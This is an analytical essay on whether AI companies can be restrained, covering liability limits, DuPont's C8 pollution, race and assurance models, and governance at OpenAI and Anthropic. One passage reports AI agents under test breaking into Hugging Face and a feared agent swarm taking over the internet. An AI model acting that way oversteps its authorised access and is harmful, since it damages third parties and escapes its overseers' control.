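Pessimists about corporate conduct think a company can endanger the public even if decent people run it. Much of the harm from a bad decision falls on strangers, and a company that refuses to make that decision may lose business to a rival that will. Kinder managers would face the same situation, so pessimists doubt that choosing better managers would help much.

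### Harms that the company does not pay for

An externality, in economics, is a cost that falls on people other than the company and its customers. A company that cares only about profit ignores such costs unless something makes it pay them. Courts can do this by awarding victims damages equal to the harm.

The threat of damages weakens when the harm is larger than everything the company owns. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company with assets of $80 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, to the public. But the company can lose only its $80 billion, so the precaution saves it just $0.8 billion, and it doesn't spend the money. Limited liability prevents the victims from pursuing the shareholders for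 the rest.

Shavell showed that the legal rule matters. The calculation above assumes strict liability, but under a negligence rule the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the company's entire expected liability of $1.6 billion (2% of $80 billion), so the precaution is worth buying. A company with only $40 billion would still skip it.

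Amodei favours liability for AI companies that fail to take reasonable care, but he denies that it is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage on thezvi, agrees that liability is vital but not enough. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and nobody has much experience with that.

How much this limit on liability matters depends on the size of the harm and of the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic, valued at more than $2 trillion, could on paper pay for a disaster of that size, but a start-up could not. Even a large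 company's share price might collapse on news of the disaster, just when the victims needed compensation. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, and there would probably be no court left to order payment.

### Why DuPont polluted

Damages can also fail to deter a company that can easily afford them. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) examines such a case. The chemical company DuPont, one of the most respected in America, used a substance called C8 to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. C8 got into the local drinking water, and DuPont knew this by 1984, when its executives met to discuss what to do. According to a memo about the meeting, the legal and medical departments were expected to favour eliminating C8 altogether, but the company kept using it for decades.

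A panel of scientists later found probable links between C8 and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales estimate the total cost to DuPont at around $1 billion.

Shapira and Zingales used internal documents that came out in the trials to test whether DuPont's executives had blundered by polluting. They ruled out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations, and concluded that polluting was rational for DuPont under reasonable assumptions about its chance of being caught, although it was very harmful to society.

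A billion-dollar bill can fail to deter a company partly because it arrives years later. To use round numbers rather than DuPont's, if a company's investors expect to earn 10% a year, a $1 billion bill due in thirty years is equivalent to about $57 million today. If the company also has only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected cost falls to about $14 million. Equipment that prevented the pollution for $20 million would then be a bad investment, however many people it protected. Those people would never know they had been protected, and a manager who bought the equipment anyway would have to justify the expense to shareholders.

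Legal liability, regulation and reputation all failed to stop DuPont from polluting. Shapira and Zingales found that one reason all three failed was that the company controlled most of the information about its pollution and when it came out. AI developers are in a similar position, because they know more than anyone else about how their unreleased models behave. But some harms from AI would come to light much sooner than cancers from pollution. A cyberattack can be obvious within days, and companies find it harder to discount a penalty that might come next year than one that might come in thirty years.

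### How a race trades safety for speed

DuPont's decision did not depend on a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models what a race could add when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system.

Each team has a level of capability, c, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI system does not cause a disaster, so a team that chooses 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one if it wins.

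A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, including the winner. A safe victory by a rival is worth 1 − e, where e is the model's measure of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both are. The leader is ahead by an amount d and chooses safety s. The other team can overtake by choosing a level just below s − d, which makes winning worth about s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore overtake if

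s − d > (1 − e)s, or s > d/e.

The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At that lead, it can choose 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and it can take every precaution and still win if enmity is 0.2 or less.

Enmity in this sense does not require malice. Amodei writes in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who sincerely believes this has a high e towards those states, and in the model a higher e makes a team take more risks. Good intentions can make the race more dangerous if they include a strong conviction that the wrong people might win.

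The table shows the chance of disaster in the model when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With this spread, the largest possible advantage in capability counts as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Number of teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability, even its own | Every team knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
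| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams increase the danger, partly because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. The average gap between first and second is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Information can also increase the danger. Teams that know nothing choose a moderate level of safety, while teams that know they are nearly tied cut their precautions to stay in front. The danger falls if differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by taking risks, because the leader can usually be careful and still stay ahead.

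These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model covers a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its level of safety once, without seeing the others' choices or being able to make a deal with them. Real companies release one model after another and can respond to what their rivals do. But close competition is a danger in the model, and the leading AI developers are close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports his estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

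### When a decent company needs assurance

Companies might avoid the race if they could hold back together. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI at the time, asked when this is likely in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five conditions that favour cooperation:

- The companies trust each other to cooperate.
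- They gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by exploiting the others' caution.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

These conditions apply both to selfish companies and to those that care about the public. An example shows why even a well-intentioned company might need the first condition.

Suppose two companies are each about to train a risky model. The chance of a catastrophe is 22% if both proceed, 20% if only one does, and zero if both hold back. A catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to outsiders, and each company gives that harm half the weight it gives its own profits. Holding back costs a company 3 units of profit.

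If its rival proceeds, a company that holds back cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 2 percentage points. This prevents 2 units of expected harm, which the company values at 1. Holding back costs it 3, so it proceeds. If the rival holds back, the company's restraint cuts the chance by 20 points. The company values the harm prevented at 10, so it holds back too. The table shows the company's total loss in each case, including the weight it gives to harm to outsiders.

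| | Rival proceeds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company proceeds | 11 | 10 |
| Company holds back | 13 | 3 |

Both companies are much better off if both hold back, and neither would then want to proceed. But if each expects the other to proceed, both will, and neither can improve matters by stopping alone. An outsider who saw only their conduct might think they had no conscience.

In this example, the company will hold back if it thinks there is at least a two in nine chance (about 22%) that its rival will too. That threshold rises if a company that holds back alone also loses customers. If holding back costs 8 instead of 3 when the rival proceeds, the company must think its rival is at least as likely to hold back as to proceed.

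The more rivals a company has, the less sure it can be that all of them will hold back. Suppose there are four rivals, and the large reduction in danger comes only if all of them hold back. If each has an independent two-thirds chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is just under 20%. The company then proceeds even at the original cost of 3, although it expects that each rival will probably hold back.

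Conscience still matters in the example. If the company gave harm to outsiders a weight of only 0.1, it would value the 20-point reduction at 2 and proceed even if it were sure that its rival would stop. To hold back alone, it would need a weight of at least 1.5, which means caring more about harm to outsiders than about its own losses. Between these extremes, the company's conduct depends on what it believes about its rivals, so even managers with good motives may need a reason to think that others will also hold back.

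### What the companies say about competition

The heads of several AI companies describe their own situation similarly. Amodei wrote in September that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", could make the risks of AI more acute. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He presumably meant competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. If so, a law meant to protect the public from cartels can also prevent companies from giving each other the assurance they need.

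In November, Amodei put more weight on legislation. He warned that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). He concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

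Anthropic's waiting period fits this reasoning. According to Business Standard, after training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that imposes only a short delay on itself, but would accept a long one if its rivals had to, is behaving as the assurance example predicts. Anthropic also describes the 14-day rule as an experiment that it may extend, which is a more innocent explanation for the short wait.

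In November 2025, OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on safety principles and share "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies at a competitive disadvantage. They added that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". That September, the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

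OpenAI has also started to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and hopes this will help the industry agree on a common measure of capability. In the race model, learning that a rival has nearly caught up makes a team take more risks. The companies in the assurance example, however, need to know whether their rivals are holding back. Perplexity figures could help with that if everyone had agreed on a limit and outsiders could check who had passed it. But Diario TI reports that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody else can verify them, and that its proposal doesn't specify who would monitor the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

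Google DeepMind sent a more mixed message on the same day. Its chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to Ya Libnan. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said that Google's models were speeding up the development of their successors and that people would continue to oversee the process. The company had released four new Gemini models in recent months. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* quotes him as saying that people were prepared to change platforms "when they saw an alternative that worked better."

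Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did not contradict each other, because a company can want everyone to slow down and also want to lead for as long as nobody does. A rival can therefore infer little from a company's endorsement of a slowdown. If Anthropic's managers were deciding whether to extend their delay, they would learn more from Google's four releases than from its support for a pact.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, interpret the statements of 30 November as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are making. That is true of some of the statements, such as OpenAI's warning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. But Amodei's warning about a single defector expresses distrust of other companies. A company with complete confidence in its own staff would still want common rules if it feared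 its rivals.

### Whether the race is as strong as it looks

Some evidence suggests that companies have more freedom than the pessimists think. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused in September. Neither company has collapsed, so companies can evidently survive a few weeks of caution.

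Falling behind may not be permanent. The race model has one winner, but several companies are selling AI successfully, and OpenAI says it wants many to succeed. Google lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, then regained it with its recent models. Customers who switch easily will leave a slow company, but they can also come back. A company that can catch up has less reason to cut its safety tests to avoid a delay of a month or two.

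Pessimists can reply that Google recovered by accelerating, and with resources that few others have. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. A lead may also become harder to reverse as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If a model that is two months ahead can be used to build the next one faster, a two-month delay could eventually leave a company much more than two months behind. Nobody knows yet how strong this effect will be, but it determines whether the competition is closer to an ordinary market or to a race with a single winner.

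The September endorsements are weak evidence of restraint on their own, because endorsing a slower pace requires almost no sacrifice. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The six-week delay is better evidence because Anthropic gave something up. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It shows that a company can sustain some caution while rivals carry on, but not that it could sustain a year's delay.

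Critics also suspect the companies' motives for talking about the race. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of rules more easily than start-ups can. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar charge. Amodei had answered such critics in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026).

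Both sides could be partly right, since a rule can slow the leading companies and still keep newcomers out. But the critics' suspicion matters mainly for choosing which rules to adopt. A company can profit from saying that competition rewards carelessness, and the claim can still be true. The argument also doesn't depend on the companies' word, because DuPont's documents came out in litigation and anyone who can follow the algebra can check the race model. The companies' statements are less reliable on how much caution sets them back. OpenAI gives no figure for the "real competitive cost" of its pause, and it has an interest in making its sacrifice sound large.

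Talk of a race can also help a company by making its speed look forced on it by rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he thinks a few unconstrained companies competing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei complained about it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can be more cautious as its lead grows, so a company clearly ahead has the weakest claim that its rivals left it no choice.

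## The case that a company can bind itself

A middle position between trusting a company's good intentions and expecting competition to defeat them is that a company can foresee temptation and bind itself in advance. Early on, when a reckless decision would earn them little, its founders can give someone else the power to stop one later. The managers of an AI developer then don't have to be exceptionally virtuous when a hasty release would make them billions, because they will no longer have the final say.

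Companies already bind themselves when they borrow. A company might promise its bank that it will keep at least $10 million in cash until it has repaid a loan. If it breaks the promise, the bank can demand its money back at once. The company cannot change the promise without the bank's consent. It also has to send the bank regular accounts, so the bank will probably notice a breach. The company accepts these terms because it gets a cheaper loan.

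The example suggests four questions to ask about any promise or legal structure that is supposed to restrain a company:

- Who can enforce it?
- Who can change it?
- Who learns of a breach?
- What does a breach cost?

The promise to the bank does well on all four questions, while Google's "Don't Be Evil" did badly on them, since nobody could enforce it, Google could drop it, outsiders could rarely prove a breach, and a breach led only to embarrassment. One bad answer can be enough to make a device ineffective. For example, a trustee who can dismiss the whole board is not much use if the managers decide what information she receives.

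### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic, which is one of these corporations, lists all three on the cover of its prospectus. Its stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

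Delaware's corporation statute doesn't specify how much weight each of these must get. A court will accept a director's decision if she was well informed, had no conflicting interest, and chose something a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors who released a risky model after seriously discussing its dangers would probably meet this standard, and so would directors who delayed the same model for a year. The law therefore protects careful directors from shareholders who want more money, but it does little to make other directors take care.

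Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. A hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack could not sue, because under the statute directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 greatly lowered this threshold. The Tech Portal reports that the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so 2% would be about $22 billion. A charity with $2 million to invest can now bring a case that previously only the largest investors could have brought. It would probably lose unless the directors had behaved outrageously, but it might obtain documents during the case.

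The other safeguards in a public benefit corporation are weaker. Under Delaware law, the board can convert it into an ordinary corporation with a simple majority of shareholder votes. Until 2020, this took two-thirds. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have it independently checked. A court that found a breach would be more likely to order the directors to reconsider their decision than to make them pay damages.

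Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. This seems wrong about enforcement. A foundation that controls a company can replace directors who neglect its mission, while a judge asked to enforce a public benefit corporation's duties will usually defer to the directors.

### OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

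OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which made it hard to divert from its purpose. It had no shareholders to demand a return. The law also requires a charity to use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can enforce that requirement in court. But a charity cannot sell shares, and OpenAI's leaders concluded that they could not train large models on donations.

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm under its control. Investors in the new arm could earn only a fixed multiple of their money, up to 100 times for the earliest, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. The nonprofit's directors owed their loyalty to its mission and could, on paper, sacrifice any amount of profit for it.

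The directors used their power in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave in, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

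Nobody disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. The dismissal failed because the staff could leave and Microsoft was willing to hire them, so enforcing the mission might have left the nonprofit in control of a company with no employees. The board may also have lacked accurate information. Former directors later testified in court that Altman had misled them. If they were right, Altman was controlling what the board knew while it was supposed to be supervising him.

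OpenAI next planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed a different restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general also insisted on the safety arrangements that Not For Private Gain described, including the Foundation's power to halt a release. OpenAI has to tell them before it makes significant changes to its governance.

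OpenAI had voluntarily capped investors' returns to reassure people that profit would not take priority, but it removed the cap in the restructuring, when it needed more capital. It could not remove the nonprofit's control as easily, because the attorneys general could block that change.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that the new structure restrains anyone much more than the old one did. He says Altman picked the current board, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it is meant to oversee. He expects no drama from the current directors but thinks founders should design for successors who may get along less well. He also suspects OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to loosen the conditions if they made it hard to sell shares to the public.

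Even so, the attorneys general are the strongest part of the arrangement. They do not work for OpenAI, own shares in it or lose their jobs if its staff resign. Their main weakness is probably that they depend heavily on OpenAI for information. The 2025 conditions are partly an external constraint, which OpenAI brought on itself by starting as a charity.

Elon Musk tried to enforce the original promise himself. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, and by the time of the trial he ran a competitor. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave the money. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him because he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. The case did bring out testimony that the public would otherwise not have heard, but few charities have a donor who can afford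 a lawsuit on that scale.

### Guardians who provoke a backlash

Fried and Idan Reiter think that giving independent people the power to override investors can defeat its own purpose. They name this danger after Ben & Jerry's in a paper that Gioino summarises. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

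In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected. Customers organised counter-boycotts, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. The boycotts cannot explain the whole fall, because Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in January 2022 also hurt the shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business.

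Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who worried most about safety lost their seats and several leading safety researchers left. By his count, Anthropic is only the third company ever to give such guardians power over investors in a for-profit business. When he spoke to Gioino in June 2026, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish its trust and remove the directors the trust had chosen. Fried approved of this "kill switch" because it would make the trustees back off before they went too far.

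The history supports his warning that formal power can collapse when nobody else supports it, though there are only three cases. His remedy suits investors better than the public. Someone who worries about a catastrophe wants the trustees to hold firm when investors are angriest, because that is probably when the most money is at stake. If the trustees give way then, they can protect the mission only when doing so costs investors little.

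### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up a trust in 2023 to help its directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company. They hold Class T shares, which pay nothing and exist to let them elect directors.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the trustees would gain power in stages, electing first one of five directors, then two, then three. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board actions. That helps them learn of a breach, although they could be notified of a board decision without knowing what engineers have found in a test.

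The last stage was to begin in May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes the company's announcement. Before then, a commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, citing a funding total from November 2024, thought the trust had probably reached its majority already, but the eight months ran only from the board's determination.

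The trust now elects four of seven directors and can remove them. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus also gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade their four directors to act, or replace them. This gives the trustees real power, but they cannot use it quickly unless those directors already agree.

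The choice of trustees matters. Four of the five seats are filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity, and the others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. He has a point about their backgrounds, but trustees can hire technical advice, and people with established careers elsewhere may find it easier to stand up to a chief executive than a researcher who hopes to work in the industry would.

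The harder problem is that people other than the trustees can change the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the listing, raised the concern that shareholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish it. Anthropic had acknowledged from the start that a large majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and defended this as a safeguard for an experiment. The concern was hard to assess because the company had not published all the relevant terms.

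### What the share listing changed

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the listing, the company asked its shareholders to approve new voting rights for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The table shows the resulting share classes, which Lichtenberg (2026) also describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

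| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the three directors the trust does not choose | No |
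| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

This protects Anthropic from impatient investors and hostile bidders. Hart and Zingales feared takeovers in which small shareholders sell a clean company to someone who will pollute, but such a takeover cannot happen here while the founders refuse to sell. Anthropic also warns buyers in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose, so shareholders will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told.

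But the founders need restraining too, and the listing increased their power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people best placed to use the kill switch are now those the trust is supposed to supervise, rather than outside investors. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's founders and staff could apparently defeat their trustees by voting.

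Their pledges to charity suggest they would use this power well. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Mowshowitz says that employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. The votes go mostly to people who have given up a good deal of money. But the co-founders still have a large financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so the fifth each can keep would be worth about $4 billion. The co-founders may also care more about winning than about money.

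Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F vote, so no single founder controls it. If they cannot reach a majority, it generally follows the split among the public's shares. Libnanews' *Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* explains that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back. The trust would then keep its four seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would stop a new owner from replacing them all at once.

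KSL also describes a smaller weakness. Nasdaq doesn't require companies under such concentrated control to have an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. But the board also has a safety and risk committee, and neither of its two members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, is a company executive.

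Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers may restrain it more than any of this. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Many of its cloud contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. On the four questions, Anthropic has bound itself more tightly to its suppliers than to the public, because the suppliers can sue, Anthropic cannot change the terms alone, and everybody will know at once if it misses a payment.

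Anthropic could afford a short pause despite these contracts. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79 billion more from the offering, according to Hindustan Times. Together, these sums would cover the year's commitments three times over, before counting any revenue. Several years of restraint would be harder to afford, because the contracts are based on Anthropic continuing to grow, which will probably require new and better models.

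### Promises to pause

Legal structure determines who makes decisions at a company, and developers use safety frameworks to try to settle in advance what those people should do about a dangerous model. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put in place the safeguards the policy required for them. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did, so it covered the hardest case, in which a rival was about to overtake Anthropic.

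Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the strictest safeguards into the second group. In return, the company promised to publish more about the dangers of its models in regular Risk Reports and to set public goals for itself in a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

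Anthropic explained that several of its assumptions in 2023 had turned out to be wrong. It had expected tests to show fairly clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. It had hoped that governments and rivals would adopt similar rules, but most had not gone nearly as far. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later models, such as security against the best-equipped states, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to bind Anthropic unilaterally while its competitors were racing ahead.

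Critics took the change as proof that the pledge had never been worth much. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a subtler objection in Time, warning that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

Other developers had already made their promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. In the February 2025 revision of its own framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards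 to the whole industry and warned that it may not adopt them unless others do too. OpenAI has since promised further changes, and Axios reported in August 2026 that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company would rewrite its safety rules.

The frameworks do poorly on the four questions. The companies wrote the frameworks, interpret them and can revise them, and outsiders learn of most breaches only if the company or an employee tells them. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to follow the framework they publish, and the state can punish those that don't. But a developer can still replace its framework with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

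### When a company should be free to change its mind

Anthropic's defence has some merit. Nobody in 2023 knew much about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and sticking to a useless test would protect no one. A pause by one company might also achieve little, as in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to train risky models. It could even make matters worse if the company that paused would otherwise have used its lead to develop better safeguards.

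But this argument was already available in 2023, when Anthropic knew it had competitors that might not follow its example. The promise to pause was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached. By then the pledge had presumably helped Anthropic attract staff and win the trust of officials, and neither group could take back what it had given in return.

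The new condition is defensible, because in the race model a team with a large lead can be careful and still win. But Anthropic judges whether its own lead is significant, and a company only a few months ahead can nearly always say that its lead is too small. Anthropic's later delay in training its next model shows that it may still pause when it wants to, but no outsider could have forced the delay.

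Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models. The two are consistent only if Anthropic expects to reach that confidence without falling far behind, or if it expects its rivals to slow down too. The promise would matter most if neither happened, and Amodei did not explain what the company would do then.

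The bank loan can be revised and still bind the borrower, because the borrower can't change the terms alone. A borrower whose plans rested on a mistake can ask the bank for new terms, and the bank often agrees if the reasons are good, though it may ask for something in return. Both sides tend to argue about whether a promise should be open to revision at all, but the loan suggests that a better question is who has to agree to the revision.

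By that standard, the weakest part of the February 2026 change was how Anthropic made it. The policy then in force let the board approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no veto. Seven weeks after the change, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. They might well have approved the new version, and their approval would have been some evidence that the company had good reasons and was not simply giving in to competition.

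A stricter rule would make the policy harder to loosen than to tighten. Anthropic could tighten it immediately, but would have to get the trustees' consent, publish its reasons and wait six months before loosening it. The wait would sometimes keep a bad rule in force, but it would give rivals, staff and legislators time to respond. It would also stop the company from dropping a safeguard in the same week that it wanted to release a model the safeguard was delaying. The rule would bind the founders and employees only if they could not set it aside by outvoting the trust.

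## Whether employees' consciences shape what a company does

Trustees and directors can stop a dangerous release only if they know about the danger, and they usually depend on staff to tell them. Optimists expect employees to speak up because they are ordinary people with consciences. Pessimists expect most employees to go along with the company, since firms have often got decent people to do harmful things without threats.

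### How conscience gets lost at work

Dividing the work is often enough to stop employees' consciences from shaping what a company does, as the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster showed. At an AI developer, an engineer, a lawyer and a salesman could all do their jobs well without learning that the model had failed a safety test. If one of them did find out, she could easily assume the safety team was dealing with it.

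Role morality is the idea that a job can permit, or require, conduct that would otherwise be wrong. A defence lawyer may do her best for a client she thinks is guilty, because the prosecution has a lawyer too and a court will decide. This reasoning is much weaker in a company where nobody has the job of arguing the other side, or where whoever has that job always loses.

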